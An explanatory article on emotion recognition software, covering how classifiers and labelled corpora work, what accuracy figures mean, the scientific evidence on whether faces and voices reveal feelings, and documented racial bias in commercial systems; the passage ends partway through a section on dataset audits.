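# Emotion recognition systems in surveillance, hiring and marketing: accuracy, misuse and regulation

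## How software assigns an emotion to a person

Emotion recognition systems assign an emotional state to a person from their face, voice, bodily signals or words. Employers, recruiters, advertisers, police forces and transport operators have bought or tested them, often under the trade name "emotion AI". In most of these systems, software turns a recording into numbers, and a statistical model relates those numbers to examples that people have already labelled. The result is a word such as "angry" or a position on a scale. The software has no access to the feeling itself, so the meaning of its output depends heavily on who labelled the examples and what evidence they used.

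The psychology behind much of this work goes back to Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who argued in 1971 that people in different cultures connect the same facial expressions with the same emotions. Later that decade they published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible facial movements. The engineering field took its name from *Affective Computing*, a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) describe the field's aim in *AffectNet* as building machines that recognise, interpret and simulate human affect, by which they mean the outward expression of feeling.

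### Categories and scales

A designer must first decide what kind of answer the system will give. The older choice is a list of categories, such as Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Many systems add contempt and "neutral". Ekman's list rests on basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions have distinct expressions shared by all human groups. Many psychologists dispute this theory. Other lists are much longer. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses 27 emotions for comments on the discussion site Reddit. According to *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025), that list started with 56 candidates.

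Software can instead place a feeling on two continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to agitated, each usually from −1 to +1. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these two axes, and the software that Mollahosseini and colleagues gave their annotators used this arrangement. For "happy", the expected range was a valence above 0 and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5, and the software displayed a warning when an annotator clicked outside it. The scales capture intensity, which a category alone cannot, and can represent a mixed state without naming it. But the size of an error doesn't show whether a prediction has the right sign. If the true valence is +0.3, predictions of +0.7 and −0.1 both miss by 0.4, but only the second labels a pleasant feeling as unpleasant. Researchers therefore often report how frequently the sign is right,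 alongside the average size of the error.

FACS codes, by contrast, record muscle movements, not feelings. Each movement is a numbered action unit: unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips and unit 6 raises the cheeks. A separate rulebook, EMFACS, matches combinations of units to emotions, so 6 and 12 together are interpreted as happiness. EmotioNet automated both steps for a million web images and labeled a face with units 1, 2, 12 and 25 (raised brows, a smile, parted lips) "happily surprised".

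### From a recording to an output

*Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how facial emotion recognition systems usually prepare an image. They detect the face and draw a box around it, locate landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, shift the image until those landmarks sit in standard positions, and correct for lighting. Older systems then computed features that engineers had designed, such as the direction of edges in each patch of the image, and passed them to a classifier. Later systems mostly use a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels.

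Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, built a typical one at Microsoft. It takes a grey image 64 pixels square, passes it through ten layers of small learned filters, and ends in eight raw scores, one for each emotion on its list. A last step called softmax turns the scores into positive shares:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

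Here z(k) is the raw score for emotion k, and the sum runs over every emotion j on the list. The software normally reports the emotion with the largest share. Because the shares add up to 1, the software gives every face an answer from the list, even when the person feels something the list omits.

For voice, the software cuts the sound into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second. In each slice it measures pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate), energy (roughly, loudness) and the spectrum (how the energy is spread across frequencies). Engineers usually compress the spectrum into a dozen or so numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The software then gives the classifier the averages and ranges of these measurements over a whole utterance. Many newer systems replace the measurements with an embedding, the list of numbers that a large network already trained on unlabelled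 speech produces internally for the utterance. Engineers then train a small classifier on these embeddings.

Text systems work in much the same way, using words instead of sound. Demszky and colleagues added one output layer to BERT, a language model from Google, and trained the combined model on labelled comments. The output layer makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each emotion, unlike softmax, so a single comment can count as both gratitude and approval. The method works best for emotions with their own vocabulary, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. It does less well on nervousness, which has few such words. General-purpose language models can now attempt the same task from a written instruction, without special training.

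Measuring body signals requires contact with the person, or at least a wearable device. The usual signals are heartbeat, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and the brain's electrical activity. Fu (2025), in *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, covers brain signals in one chapter and heart and muscle signals in another, since each needs its own cleaning and feature extraction before a classifier can use it. Systems can also combine body signals with sound and video. The winning system in a 2015 competition used a network that took in sound, video, 52 heartbeat features and 22 skin features, recorded while pairs of people worked together over a video link. Mollahosseini and colleagues report that its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.62 for valence and 0.75 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

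### Where the labels come from

All these classifiers learn from a sentiment corpus, a collection of images, recordings or texts that people have labelled. The table below shows four corpora that illustrate the main ways of making one. The posed faces come from the *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database* of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. The acted speech comes from *IEMOCAP*, for which Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded seven professional actors and three drama students.

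| Corpus | Material | Source of the emotion label | Agreement among labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn-Kanade (posed faces) | About 500 image sequences of 100 people aged 18 to 30 | Originally, the expression the poser was told to make | Not applicable to the original labels |
| AffectNet (web faces) | 450,000 hand-labelled images out of about a million | One of 12 paid annotators for each image | 60.7% on 36,000 images labelled twice |
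| IEMOCAP (acted speech) | 10,039 speaking turns, about 12 hours, 10 actors | Majority vote of three student evaluators | A majority on 74.6% of turns |
| GoEmotions (text) | 58,009 Reddit comments | Three or five raters per comment, from a pool of 82 | At least two raters share a label on 94% of comments |

Posed expressions provide the cleanest data but least resemble those in everyday life. Researchers released the Cohn-Kanade set in 2000, and by the time Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) published *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, it had become one of the most widely used test-beds in the field. The paper acknowledges a weakness in the original emotion labels, which recorded the expression the experimenter had requested. A person told to look afraid was labelled afraid, whatever their face did. Lucey and colleagues added 22% more sequences, coded every target expression by action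 unit, and revised the emotion labels. The extended set is very easy for software to classify. Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, cite 99.69% accuracy on it, compared with about 61% on AffectNet.

Mollahosseini and colleagues collected AffectNet's images by running 1,250 queries in six languages on three search engines. The queries combined emotion words with words for sex, age or ethnicity, as in "furious young lady". The results often did not match the emotion searched for. Annotators labelled 12.2% of the images from anger queries as angry and 29.5% as happy, and they labelled 2.4% of those from contempt queries as contemptuous. The finished corpus contains 146,198 happy faces and 5,135 contemptuous ones. The annotators were University of Denver employees who had attended three training sessions, but when two of them labelled the same image independently, they chose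 the same category only about six times in ten. Their ratings agreed more closely on valence, with a correlation of 0.82, than on arousal, with 0.57.

Because one person had labelled most of the images, Kim and Wallraven asked 13 people in Korea to relabel 800 of them. Of the 10,400 votes, 83% disagreed with the original label, mostly shifting to "neutral" or "happy". Kim and Wallraven had chosen these images for being confusing, so the figure doesn't represent the whole corpus, but it does show how unreliable a single label can be on hard cases. The 13 people agreed far more on valence (an average correlation of 0.87) than on which category to choose (0.55).

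The IEMOCAP actors performed memorised scripts and improvised other scenes, including one in which a furious passenger confronted an airline that had lost a bag. Evaluators watched each scene in order, with picture and sound, before choosing among nine emotions and "other". A majority agreed on an emotion for 83.1% of the improvised turns but only 66.9% of the scripted ones, which Busso and colleagues attributed to the plays moving gradually from one emotion to another. Software that receives only a voice on a telephone line has much less information than these evaluators had.

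Raters for GoEmotions had to identify the emotion the writer expressed, but they saw only the comment, without its author or thread. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users lean young and male. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Who appears in a corpus and who labels it also affect error rates between groups. Rare emotions are another problem. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which still relies on this corpus, counts 12,823 neutral comments and 39 that express grief among the training examples with a single label. Demszky and colleagues' model never identified grief correctly in their test.

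### Training on a split vote

Suppose ten raters label a photograph, and six choose anger, three disgust and one neutral. The usual procedure is to train on the majority label, so the photograph is labelled "anger" in the training data and the other four votes are discarded.

The network now sees the photograph and produces raw scores of, say, 2.0 for anger, 1.3 for disgust and 0.2 for neutral. (Three categories keep the sums short.) Softmax turns these into shares of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and the standard choice is

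loss = −log p(anger)

With natural logarithms, −log 0.60 is 0.51. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce this number across all the examples. If the network later gives anger a share of 0.98, the loss on this photograph falls to 0.02. Training therefore pushes the network towards near-certainty about a face on which four people in ten disagreed with the label, because an output that matches the raters' split exactly has a higher loss.

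Keeping all ten votes reverses the ranking. The loss becomes the sum over the three categories of each category's share of the vote times −log of the network's share, or

loss = −(0.6 log p(anger) + 0.3 log p(disgust) + 0.1 log p(neutral))

The output of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 now scores 0.90. An output of 0.98 for anger and 0.01 for each of the others scores 1.85, about twice as bad. Barsoum and colleagues tested both methods on FER-2013, a public collection of web faces, after paying ten people to relabel every image. Training on the full split of labels gave accuracy more than one percentage point higher than training on the majority label. The gain is small, but the test counted only the majority label as correct, so reproducing the labelers' disagreement earned no credit.

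Their data also suggest how many raters a face needs. The majority label from three raters matched the majority label from ten on 46% of images, compared with about 67% for five raters and more than 80% for seven. Most AffectNet images have one rater, and each speaking turn in IEMOCAP has three. Even with ten raters per image, the trained network still confused neighbouring emotions, labelling 58% of the disgusted faces in the test as angry.

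Raw agreement between raters flatters a corpus, because two people who guessed would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of images and each uses five labels equally often, they would be expected to agree on 20% of images by chance (five labels, each with a 0.2 × 0.2 probability of being chosen by both). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, which means the raters achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

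The same 70% agreement is barely better than chance if the raters have only two labels and each calls 80% of faces neutral and 20% emotional. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. This problem can arise in any corpus dominated by neutral or happy examples, so a buyer can learn little from a percentage alone. For IEMOCAP, Busso and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the statistic for more than two raters) of 0.27 over all turns, rising to 0.35 when they merge happiness with excitement and pool the rare emotions. They describe such levels as fair to moderate, and as normal for the task.

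### Three meanings of accuracy

A seller who calls a system "90% accurate" may mean any of three things. By far the most common is agreement with annotators, meaning that the system gave the same label as the human raters 90% of the time. Every score mentioned so far is of this kind. Software has scored higher than people on this measure for years. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes a public contest on FER-2013 and estimates, from a small experiment, that people identify the listed emotion about 65% of the time. The contest's winning program reached 71.2%, and *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) raised the figure to 73.28%.

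These programs had no better insight into feelings than people have. The "right" answer in that contest was a label derived from the search word that had found the image, after human labellers had removed the obvious mistakes. A program trained on 28,709 such images can learn patterns in the labelling that a person new to the test has had no chance to learn. FER-2013 is also dated in other ways, with images only 48 pixels square, but researchers still cite it. *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026) lists it among its references.

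The usual score for text is F1, which combines precision and recall. For anger, the model of Demszky and colleagues had a precision of 0.36, meaning that 36% of the comments it flagged as angry carried that label, and a recall of 0.66, meaning that it found 66% of the comments that carried the label. Its F1 for anger was 0.47, close to its average of 0.46 over all 28 categories. The average rose to 0.64 with Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, and to 0.69 with only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, so a system can look much more accurate simply because it distinguishes fewer categories.

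Agreement with self-report is a stricter standard, and closer to what most customers think they are buying. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, had six of the IEMOCAP actors label their own improvised turns. The actors matched the evaluators' majority label 60% of the time, while individual evaluators matched it 79% of the time. This comparison favoured the evaluators, whose own votes had produced the label, so Busso and Narayanan also compared each person with all the remaining labellers. Adding an actor's labels to the pool lowered agreement (kappa) in all six cases, whereas adding an evaluator's raised it in four of the six. The actors also chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, against 1.4% for the evaluators, and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "curious". On the scales for valence, arousal and dominance, the gap between actors and evaluators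 was not statistically significant.

Six actors are a small sample, and an actor's report concerns a performed emotion more than a felt one. Self-report is also limited, because people do not always know what they feel. But the result still shows that annotators' labels can differ from speakers' own reports. Suppose a system matches the annotators on 80% of clips, and the annotators match the speakers on 60%. The system's agreement with the speakers could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and more testing against annotators would not narrow the range.

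The last meaning is prediction of a later outcome, such as whether an applicant with an enthusiastic voice performs well in the job or whether a viewer who smiled at an advertisement buys the product. Matching people's self-reports is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting these outcomes. None of the four corpora in the table records what people did afterwards, so a high score on them is no evidence that a system can predict it. Product designs often assume that it can. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of patent applications for workplace emotion recognition. Many of the applications treated the software's output as the truth about a person's inner state, fit to inform decisions on hiring, firing and calling the police.

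### What speech researchers say they are building

Wong and colleagues examined the gap between the reasons researchers give for studying emotion in speech and the recordings those researchers use. They searched for papers on the topic, narrowed 7,486 results to 959 from established venues, drew a random sample of 108 spread across years and venues, and discarded 20 that were off-topic. For each of the remaining 88 papers, they recorded the stated motives, the emotions and the datasets.

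The most common motive was to make voice assistants and similar systems respond more naturally. Other motives were health care (nearly always mental health), screening emergency or customer service calls, education and entertainment. About 27% of the papers cited earlier research on speech emotion as a motive, without specifying how anyone would use the result.

The datasets bore little relation to the papers' stated purposes. Six datasets served 64% of the papers, and four of those six contain acted speech. IEMOCAP alone appeared in 41% of the papers and was used at least once for every stated purpose, although its performed dialogue best suits research on film or games. Of the sixteen papers that gave health care as a reason for the work, eleven tested their systems almost entirely on actors. None of the six datasets was made for conversational systems, the most common purpose, and people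 show less emotion to a chatbot than to another person. Wong and colleagues add that labels from outside listeners capture how third parties perceive a speaker, which is the first meaning of accuracy, while call screening and mental health support need something closer to the second.

Researchers have a respectable reason to use a shared benchmark, since it lets them compare methods and makes a paper easier to publish. Wong and colleagues accept this, and also that a different sample of papers might have produced different figures. But they object to the usual practice of optimising on a convenient dataset and leaving the application for later when mistakes can lose someone a job and systems are known to transfer badly even from one set of laboratory recordings to another. They suggest that researchers either collect speech from people who are using, or believe they are using, a real dialogue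 system, or study questions that acted speech can answer, such as how television portrays emotion.

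## Whether faces and voices show what people feel

The labels used to train emotion recognition systems record what observers saw in a face or heard in a voice. A customer who wants to know what a person felt is therefore relying on those observers to have been right. Many people assume that observers usually are, and much of the industry did too. Microsoft's website once described the emotions its software reported as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

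The central examination of whether faces show what people feel is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), whose five authors came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They grouped published studies by who took part (adults in industrialised countries, people in small remote societies, infants, people born blind) and graded each group of studies against thresholds from earlier literature. They also separated studies of production, which record how people move their faces during an emotion, from studies of perception, which record what observers infer from a face.

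Barrett is a long-standing critic of basic emotion theory, but the review tested a cruder popular belief, that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. She and her co-authors listed some of their own papers among those that had reinforced this belief. In those papers, Adolphs had studied the brain and Pollak had studied the effects of early experience, both by showing people only posed photographs of stock expressions.

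### What it takes for a scowl to mean anger

Barrett and colleagues define reliability as how consistently a facial movement accompanies an emotion, for example the share of angry episodes in which people scowl. They count 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Specificity means that the movement rarely occurs without the emotion. If people also scowl when they are confused or have indigestion, observers cannot tell from a scowl that someone is angry. Generalisability means that reliability and specificity hold across studies, situations and populations.

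Barrett and colleagues' fourth test, validity, requires evidence that the person really was angry, preferably from a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but no such measure exists. In pooled results from hundreds of experiments, skin conductance sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same during anger, and it also rose during other emotions. This is a problem for companies that sell wearable sensors as well as for psychologists. Researchers therefore ask people what they feel, or assume that a film clip chosen to frighten them has done so. Barrett and colleagues left validity unresolved and graded the evidence on the other three tests.

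### How often the expected face appears

The review's main figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis of studies in which researchers provoked an emotion and recorded the face. Durán, Reisenzein and Fernández-Dols covered 37 articles in 2017, and Durán and Fernández-Dols expanded the work in 2018 to 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. On this evidence, angry people scowl about a third of the time at most. In studies that instead correlated the intensity of the facial expression with a measure of the emotion, the average correlation was 0.31. Both results count as weak. If the 2017 version is a guide, they are also somewhat too high, because that version included studies of single muscle movements and its figures for complete expressions were lower.

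Field studies give little support to the idea that strong emotions show more clearly than the mild ones often felt in a laboratory. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and supposedly marks real happiness. All eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winners said they were.

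People come much closer to the textbook faces when a researcher asks them to pose. Students in Canada and Gabon posed for one study, and students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States for another. The evidence for a shared pose was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise, but weak for disgust and sadness. These poses show what people believe an angry face looks like. Software trained on posed pictures learns that belief, perhaps very well, but not what angry people usually do.

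Little is known about specificity, because most production studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Barrett and colleagues graded specificity "unknown" for every group of sighted adults whose expressions researchers had recorded. For anyone who wants to act on a scowl, how often people scowl without being angry matters at least as much as how often angry people scowl, which researchers have measured.

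### The evidence for universal expressions

Basic emotion theory draws most of its support from studies of perception. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce expressions, suggests that the field studied perception so much more than production partly because the theory was dominant early on.

In Ekman and Friesen's best-known experiment, people of the Fore culture in Papua New Guinea heard a short story about an emotional event and picked the photograph that matched it. Their choices agreed with the theory often enough that Barrett and colleagues rated the support as strong. Many more studies followed, and a 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 studies with more than 22,000 people from over 20 cultures. Studies of this type usually find moderate to strong agreement on what a posed face means.

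However, 95% of those 87 studies used choice-from-array, in which participants select from a few words or pictures. A person who sees a scowl and a list of six emotions cannot answer "confused" or "in pain". They can also reach the expected answer by elimination, particularly when happiness is the only pleasant word on the list. Agreement drops when researchers let people use their own words. People also readily see the same scowl as determined or puzzled when researchers pair it with a different story.

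Since 2008 researchers have returned to small, remote societies with a wider range of methods, and the results have been much less favourable to the theory. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear as a threat. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, matched faces to stories better than chance only when the right and wrong faces differed in pleasantness. Describing faces in their own words, they called scowls angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowns, wrinkled noses and gasps angry too. But in Burkina Faso, Tracy and Robins found above-chance agreement in 2008, ranging from weak for anger and fear to strong for happiness.

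There is very little evidence on how people in such societies move their own faces. Ekman asked Fore participants to show how they would look in various situations, then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students. Given six options, the students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger. For fear, they picked it 18% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during an emotion in a remote society.

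Defenders of the theory have long explained missing expressions by arguing that each emotion has a typical face, but people suppress it, exaggerate it or follow local "display rules" about what they may show. People surely do this, but infants cannot hide their feelings on purpose, and Barrett and colleagues found that infants do not reliably make the predicted faces either. In any case, the explanation makes little difference to the buyer of a system, because a camera cannot record an expression that someone has suppressed.

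### More categories, more context, larger samples

Few researchers on either side still defend a strict one-to-one match between facial expressions and emotions. Dacher Keltner, a leading proponent of universal expressions, wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that no such match exists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and her co-authors argued in a commentary accompanying the 2019 review that expressions are meaningful even if they do not map neatly onto six categories. They proposed measuring the body, voice and head movements as well as the face.

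*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* also rejects the older evolutionary rule that an emotion must have a universal facial expression to count as evolved. Jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, and pride and shame show in the body. Engineers still use the six-category scheme. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, object that it counts frustration as anger and ignores what an emotion is about.

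Larger lists of emotions seem to capture more of what people see in faces. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the faces in 4,659 photographs and rate what each expression conveyed. Using a neural network trained on the results, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. But these are meanings people attribute to faces, as in the perception studies, and nobody checked what the people in the original photographs had felt.

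Alan Cowen, a psychologist who has worked with Keltner, led a 2021 study that related facial expressions in millions of online videos to the situations in which they occurred. That study had no self-reports of emotion. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected self-reports along with 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short clips of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers, 1,332 in an English-language survey and 61 in Japan, chose from 34 emotions to describe how each clip had made them feel. The researchers then tried to predict the reported emotions from the viewers' faces.

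The predictions were good for groups. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched a clip, they could predict the average feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only "modestly accurate". One American viewer's reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression, and one Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between individuals, so an advertiser who tests a commercial on several hundred people can draw more reliable conclusions than a recruiter who studies one applicant.

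Even the group results probably overstate how much everyday faces show what people feel. The researchers told viewers to "use your face expressively" so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction after people in pilot studies said they had held back. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, also worked for Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expression.

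Context explains part of the variation between individuals. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific, and observers read the photographs differently once they knew the scenario. Barrett's favourite illustration, which appears again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose face is easy to misread when cropped from the full picture. The full picture shows her in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

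### From a scowl back to anger

Reliability runs from the emotion to the face, and a user of emotion recognition needs to go the other way. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. The user has seen a scowl and wants the probability of anger, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people are angry, and that 30% of angry people and 10% of everyone else scowl. Among 1,000 people, 100 are angry and 30 of them scowl. Of the 900 who are not angry, 90 scowl. So 30 of the 120 people who scowl are angry, which means a scowling person has a 25% chance of being angry.

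The scowl is still informative, since it raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%. But a system that flagged every scowl would be wrong about three out of every four people it flagged, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry people. The result depends heavily on all three inputs, as the table shows using invented figures.

| Assumption | Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | People who are angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
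|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Anger is rare | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Anger is common | 30% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Angry people nearly always scowl | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Others hardly ever scowl | 30% | 1% | 10% | 77% |

Even if reliability tripled to 90%, the top of the "strong" band, a person who scowls would be only as likely to be angry as not. Reducing the share of people who scowl when they are not angry from 10% to 1% helps far more, but most studies never reported that share. The row in which half the people are angry shows the effect of context. A scowl is more likely to mean anger in a queue of passengers whose flight has just been cancelled than in a library, because more of the passengers are angry to begin with.

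The same arithmetic shows why combining signals is appealing. In the starting example, a scowl is three times as common among angry people as among others, so it triples the odds of anger from 1:9 to 3:9. If voice and posture each tripled the odds again, they would reach 27:9, a probability of 75%. This assumes the signals are independent, which is optimistic because a person concentrating hard may scowl, hunch and speak curtly at once. Barrett and colleagues nonetheless favour research that combines signals, with many measurements of each person over time and in different settings.

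Faces carry some information about feelings, and how much depends on the person and the situation. People make the expected facial movements more often than chance for most of the six emotions, and Cowen and colleagues' averages would be impossible if facial movements were random. Barrett and colleagues say explicitly that these movements are not meaningless. But the evidence does not support the claim that a face identifies a person's emotional state, and a product that scores one applicant or flags one passenger depends on that claim.

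### Eight commercial classifiers against human raters

The discussion so far concerns what a perfect observer could learn from a face, but commercial software also makes errors of its own. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, gave eight products the same 937 short videos and compared their answers with those of 14 people. The versions tested are now old, and one of the products, Emotient's Facet, had already left the market after Apple bought the company.

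Across all the videos, the human raters chose the expected label 72% of the time. The products averaged 54%, ranging from 48% for CrowdEmotion to 62% for Facet. Microsoft scored 53% and Affectiva 50%.

About half the videos showed 78 people posing each of the six basic emotions on instruction. The two best products came close to the human raters on these. The other 470 videos showed students reacting spontaneously to scenes from films and television. Most of the products did worse on these than on the posed faces, although still better than chance. An earlier experiment that Dupré and colleagues cite found a steeper drop with subtle expressions. CERT, a forerunner of Facet, recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped faces and 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%.

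"Better than chance" is a low bar on the spontaneous videos, because they included 196 clips of happiness and only three of anger. A program that always answered "happy" would have been right on 42% of the clips. Three clips are also too few to judge how well a product detects anger.

The people who built the database also labeled the spontaneous clips, judging what the students felt by watching them. They did not use the students' own accounts, so the human raters' lead over the software shows only that the raters agreed with these observers more often.

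Some errors arise even earlier, when the software detects the facial movements themselves. In good laboratory images, programs matched expert coders on more than 90% of action units. In a 2017 contest that used everyday pictures, accuracy was below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Better software can reduce these errors, and probably already has to a large extent, but detecting scowls more accurately does not help when an angry person isn't scowling.

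Voices clearly carry some information about emotion. When deciding what to touch, 14-month-old infants rely more on whether a caregiver's tone is positive or negative than on the caregiver's face. As with faces, identifying a particular emotion is harder. Busso and Narayanan's evaluators often disagreed with the actors about which emotion was being expressed, even when they had video. Evidence across cultures is mixed at best. Barrett and colleagues assessed studies in which people matched posed vocal sounds to posed faces, and rated the support for universal expressions as weak among the Shuar of Ecuador and absent among the Himba of Namibia.

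The arithmetic for scowls also applies to raised voices. Callers may speak loudly because they are angry, hard of hearing or on a bad line. A call centre that buys an anger detector needs to know how often the detector flags callers who are not angry, and what share of callers are angry.

### Who has the final say

In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that however good the software became, it could not overrule a person who says they are not angry, because of the limits of measurement. Inoshita calls this conclusion "affective sovereignty", a term credited to Kim, who proposed earlier in 2026 that people should be the final interpreters of their own emotions. Kim defended this as an ethical commitment and designed rules for building it into software. Inoshita aims to show that better measurement would not remove the need for it.

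Inoshita defines the "meaning" of an emotional text or face as the full spread of labels that a whole population of annotators would give it under fixed instructions. Having more people label an example removes some of the uncertainty about that spread, but the rest is real disagreement, which extra annotators will not remove. In Inoshita's hypothetical example, five people label a text using a list of more than twenty emotions. Two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". The population may be evenly divided, or most people might say "disappointed". Five labels are too few to tell which, even if a system answers "confused" with high confidence.

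Small panels also make people look more unanimous than they are. One measure of disagreement, the Gini–Simpson index, is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give different labels:

D = 1 − Σ p(k)²

Here p(k) is the share of the population that would choose label k. If the population splits evenly between two labels, D is 0.5. A panel of n people gives an average value of only (1 − 1/n) × D, which is 0.4 for a panel of five. With a single annotator the value is always zero, so a corpus with one label per image records no disagreement. Inoshita uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, to prove the same underestimate for a wider family of measures.

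None of this settles who should decide what a person feels, so Inoshita openly adds a moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about a quantity the system cannot in principle recover. Inoshita gives the final say to the person concerned because that person has the best access to the history, goals and circumstances that give the emotion its meaning, and because wrong labels from outside can distort how people understand themselves. This is a default, and Inoshita does not claim that people are infallible about their feelings. A system may have some limited authority where annotators would hardly disagree.

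The statistics support this argument less than Inoshita suggests. For the index above, multiplying the panel's result by n/(n − 1) removes the underestimate on average. A large panel can also measure the spread of labels for a single recording precisely. With 400 annotators, the standard error for a label that half the population would choose is 2.5 percentage points. Such panels are expensive and rare, but the moral premise requires that this measurement be impossible in principle.

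More basically, a system could match the annotators' spread of labels perfectly and still be wrong about what the person felt. The point about access and the evidence that similar faces accompany different feelings support Inoshita's conclusion better.

Users who distrust what people say about themselves will most dislike the principle that people have the last word on what they feel. A border guard may want a reading of a traveller's emotions precisely because the traveller has a reason to lie. The traveller may indeed lie, but a motive to lie does not make the reading any more accurate.

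## Error rates by race, sex, age, culture and disability

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue compared how two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored 400 official portraits of black and white players from the National Basketball Association's 2016–17 season. The players were easy to compare because they were all men of similar age and build, dressed alike and facing the camera. Both systems scored black players higher on negative emotions. On average, Face++ rated them twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's software rated them three times as contemptuous.

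Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue matched players whose smiles were similar. Face++ still rated black players as angrier at every level of smiling. Microsoft's system rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap faded as the smiles widened. In *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* (The Conversation), Rhue compares Darren Collison, who is black, with Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

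Rhue measured a difference in scores, which is not quite a difference in error rates, because nobody asked the players what they felt. The two groups could also have differed in some movement other than the smile, such as a lowered brow. Still, it is hard to think of a reason why black men would be twice as angry as their white colleagues in team portraits. The smile scores, at least in the example, came from Face++ itself. If the software underrated smiles on black faces, the matched black players were smiling more widely than the white ones, and the true gap was larger than it looked.

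Rhue warned that black people might have to exaggerate their smiles to get the same scores as white people. Ifländer and colleagues count this pressure as a harm, whatever decision follows from the score. People who expect software to misread them may start to hold back their expressions, or even their feelings.

### Smiles with negative labels

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, extended the comparison to seven racial groups. They ran two research models on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs for which observers had recorded each person's apparent race. One model was trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, a collection of about 30,000 web images. They then selected 2,650 of these FairFace photographs, spread roughly evenly across races and predicted emotions, and checked which people were smiling.

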